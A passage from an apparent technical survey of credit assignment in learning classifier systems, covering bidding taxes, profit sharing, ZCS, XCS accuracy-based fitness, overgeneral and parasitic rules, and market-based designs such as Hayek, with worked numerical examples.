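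A tax on bidding takes a share of strength from every rule that bids, whether or not it wins. It falls most heavily on a rule like G, which accepts almost any message, bids in all three cycles of a trial and takes half of the final reward. If the tax takes 1 per cent of strength per bid, G's strength settles at 833 instead of 1,667. The genetic algorithm would still choose G as a parent 40 per cent of the time, down from 53 per cent.

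This tax also lowers the strength of useful default rules. Suppose a default rule bids in five situations but specific exceptions outbid it in four. It is taxed five times for each reward of 100, and its strength settles at 667, compared with 909 for a rule that wins every bid.

Neither tax helps against F, the free rider that takes half of B's income by posting a message that C also accepts. F bids, acts and earns as often as B, so any tax weakens both equally. Grefenstette left taxes out of his model of classifier systems and wrote that their effect on his analysis needed further research.

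### Splitting a payment

Holland divided payments equally in 1985. Bull and Hurst point out in *ZCS Redux* that his better-known 1986 description omits this sharing, so a designer who followed the later version could easily leave it out.

Splitting the payment matters most when the program copies rules. Suppose two situations are equally common, and the right action pays 3,000 in one and 1,000 in the other. If every rule that proposes the right action gets the full payment, the program copies the rules for the first situation three times as fast, and they eventually crowd out the rest. If the rules divide the payment, each new copy lowers the income of the other rules for the same situation. In a population of 400, the two groups settle at 300 and 100 rules, and every rule earns 10. Each group's size is then proportional to its payoff, as equations Wilson published in 1987 suggested.

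Bull and Kovacs describe two mathematical tests of this idea. In 1989, Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón modelled a population of 18 possible rules on three logical tasks. When rules did not share rewards, the genetic algorithm favoured the rules with the highest rewards and never kept a complete set. When similar rules shared their reward, it kept complete sets for two of the tasks. On the third, it kept recombining useful rules into useless ones. Preventing dissimilar rules from breeding helped with that task, but the program lost part of the solution to another.

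In 1994, Horn and colleagues calculated how long two kinds of rule would survive together before chance eliminated one. When rules shared payment, both kinds lasted a very long time even in small populations, but sharing protected them less as the situations they covered overlapped more.

Splitting therefore protects useful rules in low-paying situations from better-paid rules elsewhere. It also reduces the advantage of F's copies, as the earlier example showed, but F still receives payment.

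### Profit sharing

Profit sharing stops rules from paying one another. The program waits until a reward arrives and then adjusts every rule that has acted since the last one. Grefenstette adapted this method from Holland and Reitman's system of 1978, and called the stretch between two rewards an episode. Each active rule pays one bid and receives the same fraction of the reward:

new strength = old strength − b × old strength + b × reward

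When b is 0.1, a reward of 500 raises a rule's strength from 100 to 140. Each update shrinks the gap between the strength and the reward by a tenth, here from 400 to 360, so the strength moves towards the average reward of the episodes in which the rule acts.

With this repair, rules early in a chain learn as quickly as late ones. In the A, B, C chain, with a reward of 1,000 and b at 0.1, all three rules would pass a strength of 900 on trial 21. Under the bucket brigade, A did not pass 900 until trial 51.

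Grefenstette compared the two methods on a task with ten states, seven rules and no genetic algorithm. Each episode took three steps and began in one of two states, chosen at random. The rules led from the first state to a reward of 1,000. In the second state, the system had to choose between rule R4, which led to no reward, and R5, which led to a reward of 300. Rule R6 followed R4, but it also made the last move on the path to the reward of 1,000. The table gives some of the rules' strengths after 1,000 episodes.

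| Rule | Reward at the end of the episode | Strength under profit sharing | Strength under the bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0 | 4 | 644 |
| R5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | 1,000, or 0 after R4 | 999 | 531 |
| R7 (follows R5) | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R6 earned well from one route and paid R4 on the other, so R4 ended up more than twice as strong as R5. Westerdale had described this fault. Under profit sharing, R4 received nothing and soon stopped winning. The average reward was 628 under profit sharing and 526 under the bucket brigade, out of a possible 650.

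Profit sharing also stops strength from building up in loops, since X and Y can no longer pass strength to each other. But it still rewards rules that contribute nothing. Suppose Grefenstette's system had contained a rule that acted alongside the others in every episode and changed nothing. Its strength would have settled near the system's average reward of about 630, twice the strength of R5 or R7, although the system needs both of those rules to get any reward from the second starting state. An unnecessary rule in a successful chain would also receive full credit, because the formula ignores how many steps the episode took.

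Profit sharing depends on episodes that match the task. In chess, the right episode is probably a whole game. If the program also gave a reward for capturing a piece, the capture would end the episode, and earlier moves would get no credit for a later win. The program must also record which rules have acted, and Grefenstette thought the method might not suit systems in which many chains run in parallel. *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* (1994) describes the choice between profit sharing and the bucket brigade as a dilemma, because profit sharing typically performs clearly better but needs more memory and more peak computation.

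### Judging whole sets of rules

Stephen Smith's LS-1 (1980) scored complete rule sets rather than individual rules. It kept a population of these sets, ran each one on several tasks and copied the sets in proportion to their results. It then swapped parts between the copies, so that (A, B, C, D, E) and (a, b, c, d, e) could produce (A, B, c, d, e) and (a, b, C, D, E). LS-1 learned maze tasks and played poker successfully against another program.

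A useless rule has little opportunity to spread here, because it cannot gain copies at the expense of the other rules in its set. Suppose two sets are alike except that one contains a rule that lowers its average reward from 100 to 90. That set gets nine copies for every ten of the other, and after 20 generations the other outnumbers it by about eight to one. When exchanges produce sets with and without a particular rule, comparing them is also a crude test of the effect of removing the rule.

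A rule that does no harm can still spread by belonging to a good set. The program can penalize such rules by subtracting a set's computing time from its reward, and Grefenstette mentioned that a reward could account for the resources used to run rules. Like the removal test, the comparison can also undervalue rules for rare situations, because a run of 20 tasks will seldom include them.

LS-1 also had trouble with groups of rules. Rules close together on the list were likely to be copied together, but the program had no good way to identify which ones cooperated. It reversed random sections of the list, which helped only slightly.

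Grefenstette's RUDI (1988), short for "rule discovery", used a different measure for each decision:

- **Which rule acts:** RUDI chose among the matching rules by their strength under profit sharing, which predicts the final reward.
- **Which rules stay together:** It sorted each set by strength under the bucket brigade. Rules that often act in the same chain have similar strengths, so sorting puts them side by side. The program then rotated the list by a random amount and exchanged sections with another set.
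- **Which sets survive:** It copied whole sets according to their average reward.

A high strength could therefore help a rule act, but could not by itself get the rule copied. EURISKO and Holland's classifier systems had used a single score for both acting and copying.

The main test was a grid of 288 states, nine rows deep. At each of eight steps, the program moved left, straight on or right. The final rewards ranged from 0 to 1,000 and formed two peaks, so a mistake in the first few steps could make the best rewards unreachable. RUDI kept 50 sets of 64 rules and made 2,500 evaluations of 20 tasks each, or 400,000 steps. The table gives the average of five runs.

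| System | What it used | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| RUDI | Whole sets, profit sharing, sorting by bucket-brigade strength | 943 |
| LS-1.5 | Whole sets, profit sharing | 791 |
| LS-1.0 | Whole sets, random choice among matching rules | 724 |
| Classifier system | Profit sharing | 632 |
| Classifier system | Bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random moves | No learning | 250 |

Adding profit sharing to LS-1 gained 67 points, and sorting gained another 152. The bucket brigade was therefore useful evidence of which rules worked together, though it was the weaker guide to which rules were good. Grefenstette found similar results on other problems, but warned that the figures for the two classifier systems depended on settings that nobody had much experience choosing.

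He did not test RUDI against planted parasites. Since only one rule acted at a time and every task took exactly eight steps, neither F nor a needless link could arise. In a task that allowed needless links, sorting might even help them, because such a link has the same bucket-brigade strength as its useful neighbours and RUDI would tend to copy them together. The result is good evidence that separating the measures improved learning, but weaker evidence about how well RUDI would resist parasites.

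### Shorter chains and limits on linking

Other designers kept the bucket brigade but tried to shorten the path credit had to travel. The hybrid that Liepins and colleagues tested on simple mazes in 1989 added classifier chunking and backwards averaging. Chunking generally means joining several steps into one, and backwards averaging, as its name suggests, spreads a result over the steps before it.

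Chunking could remove a middleman if the new unit went directly from the first rule's condition to the last rule's action. If the unit instead repeated every step of a successful sequence, it would keep any useless steps. The improvement in the mazes could have occurred in either case, so it does not show whether chunking removed middlemen.

Liepins and colleagues tentatively compared the hybrid to Richard Sutton's Adaptive Heuristic Critic, which learns to predict future reward and reinforces an action according to how much the prediction improves after it. A step that leaves the prediction unchanged gets no reinforcement, so this method would not reward needless links, but it would still reward a bystander rule that was active during a useful step.

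In 1987 Wilson proposed arranging behaviour in a hierarchy in which every payment chain is short. In Grefenstette's restaurant example, "enter the restaurant", "get a table" and "eat" form one chain, while "find the door" and "open the door" form another at a lower level. Strength passes only between modules at the same level. If three high-level steps each consisted of four simple actions, the sequence would have twelve actions, but no payment chain would need to be longer than four.

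This also limits which rules can collect from one another. A useless rule in the door-opening chain could not send a message directly to "eat" and take a share of its payment. It could still take half the income of a useful rule at its own level, and two rules at that level could still form a loop. The limit would also block some useful links, such as Holland's "going home" rule, which passes credit directly from the end of a plan to its beginning. Wilson's purpose was to reinforce long sequences faster. Grefenstette thought the approach was promising but needed further work.

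### ZCS: removing the message list

In 1994, Wilson removed much of the machinery that parasites had exploited. His "zeroth-level" classifier system, ZCS, had no message list and no bids, and ignored specificity when it calculated payments. Using Wilson's settings, it works as follows:

1. The program finds every rule that matches the current input.
2. It chooses one of the proposed actions at random, favouring those whose rules have the most strength. The rules that proposed the chosen action form the action set.
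3. Each rule in the action set pays a fifth of its strength into a common bucket.
4. The program keeps 71 per cent of the bucket and divides it equally among the previous action set.
5. If a reward arrives, the current action set divides a fifth of it equally.
6. Matching rules that proposed a different action lose a tenth of their strength.

With a reward of 1,000, the last action set settles at a total strength of 1,000, the one before it at 710 and the one before that at 504. An unnecessary step therefore lowers the strength of every action set before it, which did not happen under Holland's scheme.

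F cannot exist in ZCS because rules have no messages to sell. X and Y cannot pay each other by message either, and if the program moves back and forth between two situations, 29 per cent of every payment disappears. A rule that accepts everything pays the same fraction as any other, so it loses the advantage of low bids. Only rules that proposed the chosen action are paid, so a rule can no longer earn just by being active at the right moment. A superfluous rule can still propose the same correct action as other rules and take an equal share of the payment, but it then serves as a working backup.

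The tax in step 6 applies only to rules that match, so a rule for a rare situation keeps its strength between uses. A rule that never matches also keeps its strength, and is removed only when the genetic algorithm picks it for replacement. The tax can weaken good rules, however. Suppose two actions are possible in situations that look identical, and the first is right in 1 per cent of them and the second in 99 per cent. If the program happens to try the first action several times when it is right, the tax weakens the better rules, those for the second action. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, described this fault and expected severe cases to be rare. Wilson regarded the tax as provisional.

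Removing the message list also removed the system's memory. Following Wilson's suggestion, Cliff and Ross added a small register that rules could read and change. A one-bit register was enough for a simulated animal to find food in a maze where two places looked the same but required opposite moves. They doubted that the method would work for tasks that needed much more memory.

They also replicated Wilson's results with the original ZCS, and then tried a task they expected to be easy, in which the animal had to follow a single path through trees to food. Every square looked different, and each had only one correct move. ZCS learned a path of six squares well. At nine squares, its performance occasionally collapsed, and on paths longer than eleven squares, it did worse than random movement during its worst spells. In one run on a thirteen-square path, it performed badly for about 500 trials.

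Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes. The first was that the genetic algorithm filled the population with rules for squares near the food. On a path of 14 squares, the animal crossed the square nearest the food in every trial, but it crossed the farthest square only when it started there. Repeated discounts also made the reward for the nearest square about 85 times the reward for the farthest. If 400 rules were divided among the squares in proportion to the discounted reward alone, the nearest square would have 117 rules and the farthest between one and two. A single unlucky replacement could then delete the only rule that gave the correct move from the farthest square.

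The second cause was overgeneral rules. The second and seventh squares on the path differed in only two of their eight neighbours, so one rule could match both. Its move was right at the second square, where it earned a large reward, but wrong at the seventh, where the correct rules were few and weak. When Cliff and Ross trained ZCS on a four-square path and then examined its choices on an 18-square path, it strongly favoured wrong moves in eight squares it had never visited. They thought such rules survived because ZCS did not penalise inaccuracy.

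Bull and Hurst later found that splitting rewards could eliminate overgeneral rules without such a penalty. In their model, action 0 earned a reward of 3,000 on input 0 but only 8 on input 1, while action 1 earned 1,000 on either. A rule that always recommended action 0 averaged 1,504, more than the correct rule for input 1. Rules for the 3,000 reward took over the whole population when rewards were not split. Splitting them let correct rules for both inputs survive, and the overgeneral rule died out. In a population of 400, equal shares come to between 10 and 12.5, so the overgeneral rule earned no more than the others on input 0, and less on input 1.

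When Bull and Hurst raised the payoff from 8 to 800, the overgeneral rule returned, because each copy's share of 800 stayed large until there were many copies. In a more complete model of ZCS, the rule disappeared when each payment changed strengths by a fifth, the setting Wilson had used, but persisted when the change was four fifths. With suitable settings, ZCS itself also performed optimally on the path task it had failed in 1995.

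Cliff and Ross's failures were therefore avoidable with the right settings, but Bull and Kovacs considered ZCS particularly sensitive to those settings. A rule's fitness in ZCS still depended on how much reward it received, not on how reliably it received it. Wilson changed this a year later in XCS.

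## Scoring rules by accuracy: from XCS in 1995 to the present

A program can overrate a rule even when it records every reward correctly and no rule takes another's reward. A task with two equally common states and two actions shows this. Action 0 earns a reward of 1,000 in state X, action 1 earns 200 in state Y, and wrong actions earn nothing.

Suppose the program holds the rules X:0, Y:1 and any:0, each written as condition:action. The rule any:0 takes action 0 in both states. As in ZCS, the program updates every rule that proposed the chosen action, but each rule receives the full reward. The strength of X:0 settles at 1,000 and the strength of Y:1 at 200. The rule any:0 earns 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its strength settles around 500.

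In Y, any:0 outbids the correct rule, Y:1, by 500 to 200, so the system earns nothing there and averages 500 per trial overall. Deleting any:0 raises the average to 600, because X:0 still handles X and Y:1 can now act in Y. The overgeneral rule is therefore parasitic by the removal test, although it received only rewards that its own action had earned.

The figure of 500 is a true average over both states, but using it to choose an action in Y is a mistake, because action 0 is worth nothing there. Choosing actions at random in proportion to strength does not help much. The program then tries action 0 less often in Y, which raises the rule's average to about 574, but it still makes the wrong choice there about 74 per cent of the time.

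### Strong overgeneral rules

The computer scientist Tim Kovacs called a rule like any:0 a strong overgeneral. This is an overgeneral rule that, in some state where it is wrong, is stronger than a correct rule it competes with. An overgeneral rule that is weaker than the correct competing rules does much less damage, because it seldom decides what the system does.

In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs set out the minimal conditions for such rules and showed that they depend on the reward function, the table of what each action earns in each state. In the example, the average reward of any:0 is 1,000 multiplied by the share of trials that begin in X, so it beats Y:1 whenever that share exceeds one fifth. If the correct action earned 1,000 in both states, Y:1 would earn 1,000 and any:0 would average less however common X was, so any:0 could never be the stronger rule.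 Strong overgenerals need what Kovacs called a biased reward function, which here means that correct actions earn different amounts in different states.

In a task with immediate rewards, a designer can avoid that bias by giving every correct answer the same reward. There may be good reasons not to, however. For example, the designer of a pipeline controller might want to reward finding a leak more than making a correct routine adjustment.

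The designer has much less control in a task with several steps. In *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000), Kovacs showed that the long-term values of actions are biased in any non-trivial task of this kind. Suppose food is worth 1,000 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.71, as in ZCS. The correct move is worth 1,000 next to the food and 358 three steps earlier. A wrong move that leaves the animal in place at the earlier square is worth 254. A rule that makes the same move at both squares, correct at the near one and wrong at the far one, averages 627, which is more than the 358 for a rule that makes the correct move at the far square. The rules that Cliff and Ross found on their long path had this advantage.

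Kovacs compared XCS, Wilson's accuracy-based system of 1995, with a strength-based system called SB-XCS. Strong overgenerals had high fitness in SB-XCS but not in XCS. His analysis greatly simplified classifier systems, so it is better evidence about which faults can occur than about how often they do.

Larry Bull reached a similar result in *On accuracy-based fitness* (2002) by modelling how selection changes the numbers of correct and incorrect rules in a task with immediate rewards. According to Bull and Kovacs, when rules did not share rewards, strength-based selection could favour an incorrect rule until the correct one died out. Accuracy-based selection worked against the incorrect rule however small its error.

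### How XCS calculates fitness

Each rule in XCS has a predicted reward, a running estimate of the prediction's error, and a separate fitness that determines how likely the rule is to be copied. Wilson took his interest in accuracy, and the idea of breeding only rules that apply together, from Booker's GOFER-1 of 1982.

When an input arrives, XCS finds the matching rules and groups them by action. For each action, it averages the rules' predictions, giving fitter rules more weight. It usually takes the action with the highest average in half of the trials and a random action in the other half, so that it keeps learning about actions it does not prefer. After the reward P arrives, XCS updates each rule that proposed the chosen action:

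1. error = old error + β × (|P − old prediction| − old error)
2. prediction = old prediction + β × (P − old prediction)
3. accuracy = 1 if the error is below a threshold; otherwise coefficient × (threshold / error)^exponent
4. relative accuracy = accuracy / total accuracy of the rules that proposed the action
5. fitness = old fitness + β × (relative accuracy − old fitness)

The learning rate β is between 0 and 1. For a new rule's first few updates (about five when β is 0.2), XCS instead sets fitness to the plain average of the relative accuracies so far. This limits the influence of an arbitrary starting value.

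Step 3 uses one version of the accuracy formula. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, by Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, traces three successive versions. The table uses a threshold of 10, a coefficient of 0.1 and an exponent of 5.

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X:0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| X:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y:0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y:1 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
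| any:0 | 500 | 500 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| any:1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The rule any:0 predicts 500 and always misses by 500, because it receives either 1,000 or nothing. Its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)^5. The correct rule Y:1 receives only 200, but it predicts that amount exactly and has an accuracy of 1.

These two rules propose different actions, so XCS doesn't compare their accuracies directly. In Y, it compares any:0 with Y:0, which accurately predicts that action 0 will earn nothing. The expected reward is therefore almost zero for action 0 and 200 for action 1, so XCS correctly chooses action 1.

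### Where copying takes place

In 1995 Wilson restricted copying to rules that matched the current input, so a rule that earns 200 in one state no longer has to compete to be copied with a rule that earns 1,000 in another. In 1998 he restricted it further, to rules that also proposed the chosen action. Different actions may require different generalisations, and mixing their conditions can produce useless offspring. Bull, in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems*, reports that this second change made no significant difference to performance on two simple tasks, but did reduce the number of different rules when the actions required different generalisations.

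XCS can delete any rule in the population but is more likely to delete one from a crowded group. It also copies rules in a group only when enough time has passed since it last did so. These measures spread the rules fairly evenly over the states, whereas the genetic algorithm in ZCS had filled the population with rules for squares near the food.

XCS also favours general rules that remain accurate. If two rules are equally accurate but one applies to twice as many states, it has about twice as many chances to be selected as a parent. Deletion does not offset this advantage, so the general rule gradually replaces the narrower one. A rule that is too general has even more chances, but its low accuracy means it is seldom selected when accurate rules are present.

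### Multiplexers, mazes and random rules

Wilson first demonstrated XCS on a maze and on the multiplexer, a standard test for classifier systems. In the six-bit multiplexer, the first two bits are an address that selects one of the other four, and the correct answer is the value of the selected bit. For the input 001010, the address 00 selects the third bit, so the answer is 1. The program has to discover which bits matter for each address.

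One accurate rule is "if 001###, answer 1", which ignores the last three of the six bits and is still always right. Another, "if 001###, answer 0", is always wrong but accurately predicts a reward of zero. Sixteen rules of these two kinds cover all 64 inputs and both answers. Kovacs emphasised in 1997 that XCS could learn complete, accurate and minimal sets of rules for problems like this.

A high score on a small multiplexer is weak evidence that the genetic algorithm works. In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber restricted XCS to its initial random rules and still obtained high accuracy on small functions. By a rough calculation, if each position in a condition is # with a probability of one third, a random population of 400 contains about 35 rules that match any given six-bit input, at least four of them accurate. XCS can therefore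 do well just by giving the accurate rules more weight. With 20-bit inputs, a random population of 2,000 would contain an accurate matching rule for only about one input in fifty.

This result is less damaging to the idea of using accuracy to score rules, because it suggests that the formula can pick out the few good rules in a random collection, which a strength-based system could fail to do when rewards are biased. It does not support the further claim that copying these rules will produce better ones.

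Bull tested YCS, a simplified version of XCS, on the larger and harder 20-bit multiplexer, which has more than a million possible inputs. With 2,000 ordinary rules, the program reached perfect performance after about 60,000 trials, averaged over twenty runs. With 1,000 rules, it did not do so reliably in the time allowed.

### When an inaccurate rule has no competition

Fitness in XCS depends on a rule's accuracy relative to other rules. As Lanzi pointed out, the only rule that applies in a situation therefore gets a high fitness there even if it is inaccurate. It may then reproduce and lower performance, a danger that Wilson had already noticed.

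If Y:0 is missing from the table, any:0 is the only rule for action 0 in Y, so its relative accuracy is 1. The expected reward for action 0 is 500, because a rule's fitness doesn't affect an average over that rule alone. XCS chooses action 0 over the correct action and receives no reward. The problem ends if copying and mutation produce Y:0, which takes nearly all the relative accuracy once XCS has tested it.

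Y:0 always recommends the wrong action, but XCS needs it as long as any:0 is present. If any:0 has died out, deleting Y:0 changes nothing, so the removal test makes it look parasitic. Rules like Y:0, which accurately predict failure, take up much of the population. UCS, a later version for tasks in which a teacher supplies the correct answer, saves that space by keeping only the rules for the highest-reward action. It also uses the same fitness value to guide the search for new rules and to weight each rule's vote.

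### Noisy rewards

The accuracy formula penalizes a rule for unpredictable rewards. Kovacs used this to design what he called fit overgenerals, rules that are too general but still have high fitness in XCS. They arise when rewards vary more in some states than in others. XCS is therefore vulnerable to differences in the variability of rewards, while strength-based systems are vulnerable to differences in their size.

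Suppose there are four equally common states. In three of them, action 0 always earns 400. In the fourth, it earns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, an average of 500. A rule for only the fourth state correctly predicts this average but has an error of 500, like any:0. A rule for all four states predicts 425. Its prediction is off by 25 in the first three states and by an average of 500 in the fourth, so its overall error is about 144.

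With the settings used above, the general rule is about 500 times as accurate as the correct narrow rule. It therefore has nearly all the relative accuracy in the noisy state, where XCS predicts a payoff of about 425 for action 0. If action 1 always earns 450 in that state, XCS selects action 1 and earns an average of 50 less per visit than it would with action 0. Deleting the general rule would remove this loss.

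Noise also weakens XCS's main defence against ordinary overgeneral rules. In the example with X and Y, correct rules are about three billion times as accurate as any:0. If noise gave a correct rule an error of 400 and an overgeneral rule had an error of 500, the correct rule would be only three times as accurate. The genetic algorithm would still favour the correct rule, but a few chance deletions could eliminate it.

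### Mistakes that the program rarely sees

An overgeneral rule looks perfect until a state occurs in which it fails. Suppose a rule earns 1,000 in 199 uses out of 200 and nothing in the other. Its long-run average error is just under 10, which meets the standard for full accuracy.

In practice its error jumps whenever it fails. With β at 0.2, one failure raises the error from 0 to 200, and the error drops below 10 again after 22 successes. If failures come at regular intervals, the rule counts as fully accurate in about 178 of every 200 uses. A smaller β makes each jump smaller, but the estimates take longer to settle. A prediction moves nine tenths of the way to its true value in 11 updates when β is 0.2 and in 114 when β is 0.02.

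Bull tested a milder imbalance on the 20-bit multiplexer, with one answer four times as common as the other. An overgeneral rule that always gave the common answer would have an error of 320, compared with 500 when both answers were equally common. Tests on evenly mixed inputs showed that the program did not handle the imbalance with 2,000 ordinary rules.

Bull used a different kind of rule that did work. Each condition had a separate prediction and error for every possible action, so a single rule could predict 1,000 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Information about the rarer answer then stayed in the population, and the program could correct its generalisations later in the run. This design also needed only half as many rules on the balanced multiplexer.

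The benefit depends on whether the same condition suits every action. Bull added a bit to the task that affected only wrong answers, determining whether they earned 500 or nothing. With 1,000 of the new rules, the program could no longer solve the problem. With 2,000, it solved the problem using either old or new rules, with no statistically significant difference in learning speed. On a 37-bit version, the program learned significantly faster with the new rules. Bull describes another remedy, by Albert Orriols-Puig and Ester Bernadó-Mansilla (2008), which adjusts the learning rate and the frequency of copying. It improved learning on unbalanced tasks but works only when there are two possible answers.

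### Subsumption and absumption

XCS can remove some redundant rules by subsumption. When it makes a new rule, it checks whether an existing rule with the same action covers every state the new rule matches. If the existing rule has a low error and enough experience, XCS discards the new rule and adds another copy of the more general one. For example, "if 001###, answer 1" can replace "if 0011##, answer 1", because the fourth bit makes no difference.

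A general rule can absorb more specific ones before its mistakes appear. If the program has seen only state X, any:0 has a prediction of 1,000 and no error. It can absorb both X:0 and Y:0, leaving it with no competition when Y appears, the situation that Lanzi described. XCS limits this risk by requiring a minimum number of updates before a rule can absorb others. If the minimum is 20, a rule that fails once in a hundred uses has an 82 per cent chance of reaching it without a failure. Requiring 299 updates would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but redundant rules would stay in the population much longer.

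Absumption works in the opposite direction. When a rule turns out to be right in some states and wrong in others, the program replaces it with a narrower version. In the two-state example, it would turn any:0 into X:0 or Y:0, both of which are consistent.

Longer conditions make it harder to choose which bit to specify. In the six-bit multiplexer, the rule "if #01###, answer 1" is right when the first bit is 0, but when the first bit is 1, the correct answer depends on a bit the rule ignores. Specifying the first bit as 0 gives 001###, which is always right. Specifying the fourth bit instead would leave the rule overgeneral and halve the number of inputs it covers.

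Absumption also needs a way to distinguish inconsistency caused by overgeneral rules from that caused by noisy rewards. If a correct action sometimes fails by chance, a program that narrows every inconsistent rule will keep splitting correct rules until no # remains. Subsumption cannot merge the resulting rules if noise keeps their errors above the threshold.

### Long sequences of actions

XCS passes reward back through a sequence by giving earlier rules a discounted share of the best prediction in the next state, so predictions for the early steps of a long sequence can take many trials to become accurate. In *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, Drugowitsch and Barry proposed updating several earlier steps at once. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions, which lets a reward reach them without waiting for each intermediate prediction to change. They expected this to speed up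 learning because it had done so in Q-learning, a closely related method.

The error threshold causes a second problem, which faster credit does not solve. Suppose the animal should go left at one square and right at another, and the correct move at each leaves it eight steps from the food. If the final reward is 1,000 and each step discounts it to 71 per cent, the correct move is worth about 65 and a wrong move that wastes one step is worth about 46.

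A rule that always goes left averages about 55 over the two squares and is off by about 9.4, which is below the threshold of 10, so XCS counts it as fully accurate. A rule that always goes right has the same prediction and the same accuracy. Both are more general than the correct rules, so they have more opportunities to reproduce. If they take over, their equal predictions give XCS no basis for choosing a direction at either square.

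Lowering the threshold to 5 would expose both rules, but it would also make XCS less tolerant of noise. A single threshold for the whole task has to suit both squares beside the food, where a mistake can lose hundreds of points, and distant squares, where it loses fewer than twenty.

Researchers have developed theory about XCS to replace trial and error in choosing such settings. In 2004 Martin Butz, Kovacs, Lanzi and Wilson analysed how copying and deletion push rules towards accuracy and generality. In 2007 Butz and colleagues used a probability model to study how well a population keeps rules for every group of states, and how this affects the amount of computation needed. A larger population is less likely to lose its last good rule for a state by chance, but it takes longer to test.

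### Accurate rules that add nothing

Accuracy measures how well a rule predicts reward, not how much the rule contributes to it. In the robot example, the lamp rule and the steering rules all act in every run, so they would have the same average reward and error, and the accuracy formula would give them equal fitness.

XCS prevents this case because it takes one action at a time and updates only the rules that proposed it. Free riders that post useless messages cannot arise either, since XCS, like ZCS, has no message list. XCS can still contain duplicate rules. If two identical rules are the only ones that propose an action, each gets half the relative accuracy and, as in ZCS, serves as a backup for the other.

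Partly overlapping rules are harder to deal with because neither can absorb the other, even when both are accurate and as general as possible. They compete to become parents in the states they share, so each gets copied less often than it would alone. Kovacs and Tindale examined this in 2013 and proposed a different way of choosing parents. On the 11-bit multiplexer, their method may have performed slightly better than copying within groups, and it kept a wider variety of rules. Bull pointed out that the multiplexer contains no overlap of this kind, so the extra variety may explain the improvement. He had not tested his own multi-action rules on overlapping problems either.

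## Conserved money and ownership: learning systems built as markets, 1987 to the present

XCS deals with parasites by changing what a rule's score measures. Other designers kept payment as the measure and blamed the payment system. In their view, a useless rule profits because the program lets it create money or take a share of something that no rule owns. They expected useless rules to go broke if money could only be transferred and everything worth paying for had an owner.

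### Credit that only changes hands

Holland's scheme did not guarantee that payments balanced, so a loop of rules could create money. Jürgen Schmidhuber was among the first to rule this out, in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He wanted programs that could improve their own methods of learning, and named EURISKO and Haase's Cyrano as one source of ideas. Another source, neural networks and genetic algorithms, led him to designs he called PSALMs, in which competing agents could create other agents, connect them and assign credit to them. Total credit changed only when reward came in from outside or credit was used up.

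Conservation does not prevent theft, because a rule could move 50 points from another rule's account to its own without changing the total. The program therefore also has to control which rules can move points from which accounts. The thesis contains no evidence of how PSALMs handled this problem. Schmidhuber admitted that his results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and he thought the available computers were far too weak to make such cases likely.

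From 1994, Schmidhuber tried a different approach to self-modifying programs, summarised in his *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020). A program's changes to itself were justified by growing statistical evidence that it had received reward faster since making them. This approach needs no market, but a useless change made just before a useful one could get credit for the faster reward that the useful one caused.

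His second conserved system was a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Schmidhuber (1989), in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*, treated weight as money. The units compete in groups, and only the unit with the largest input in each group becomes active. When an active unit helps activate another, the connection between them gives up a small fraction of its weight to the connections that activated the first unit one step earlier, in proportion to what each contributed. If it gives up 0.005 and two connections contributed 0.6 and 0.4, they receive 0.003 and 0.002. The network's total weight changes only when reward adds to it or the input units remove some.

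The network solved small problems, but its solutions were often unstable. One problem was exclusive-or, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With three units in its middle layer, the network found a solution after about 155 presentations of each of the four input patterns, but further training could spoil it. A stable solution took about 674 presentations of each pattern, and with two middle units Schmidhuber could not get one. He blamed close contests between units, in which a slight change in weight could change which unit won. None of these tests included a planted parasite.

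He also noticed that a group of units could keep activating itself while weight circulated within it. He regarded such loops as a possible short-term memory. Conservation prevents a loop from increasing its own total weight, but the loop can survive indefinitely if it loses no weight as it runs.

### A market for EURISKO's heuristics

Miller and Drexler proposed charging heuristics for running. They argued that Lenat's protected code would stop parasites only if it covered every heuristic that assigned value to others, and that a large part of the program could then no longer evolve.

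Forbidding heuristics to reward themselves would not be enough either. Suppose heuristic J often gives heuristic A a high score, and A can pass some of its resources to J. The payment gives J more influence, so its existing high scores for A count for more. This can arise without planning, because any variant of A that happens to support J will do better than one that doesn't. Miller and Drexler called this a kickback. They predicted it from evolutionary reasoning and did not report seeing it in EURISKO.

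In the proposed market, a heuristic would pay for processor time, storage and the services of other heuristics. It would charge its users enough to cover these costs, plus a royalty for its creators. Suppose two useless heuristics start with 100 units of money each, and each spends 1 unit on computing per run. Paying each other would not increase their combined money, so both would be broke after 100 runs unless somebody else paid them.

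If a heuristic had several creators, they would split its royalties under a contract made beforehand, so a latecomer such as H59 would have received nothing. The money would come from an outside funder that paid only for final results. Heuristics inside the system could still judge intermediate work by investing their own money in it, which they would lose if they judged badly.

Miller and Drexler described many of their conclusions as hypotheses to test, and their paper contains no working market of this kind. It mentions classifier systems only for their genetic algorithms. Eric Baum, at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, later applied the argument to Holland's design and built a program to test it.

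### One owner at a time

Baum called his program Hayek. It consists of agents, each a small piece of code with an amount of money called its wealth. At any moment one agent owns the whole world, meaning the puzzle that the system is trying to solve. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, give the following procedure:

1. Every agent simulates its own code on the current state and returns a number, its estimate of what the resulting state is worth.
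2. It bids that number, or its entire wealth if that is less.
3. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and takes over the world.
4. The new owner carries out its actions and keeps any reward.
5. The program holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid.

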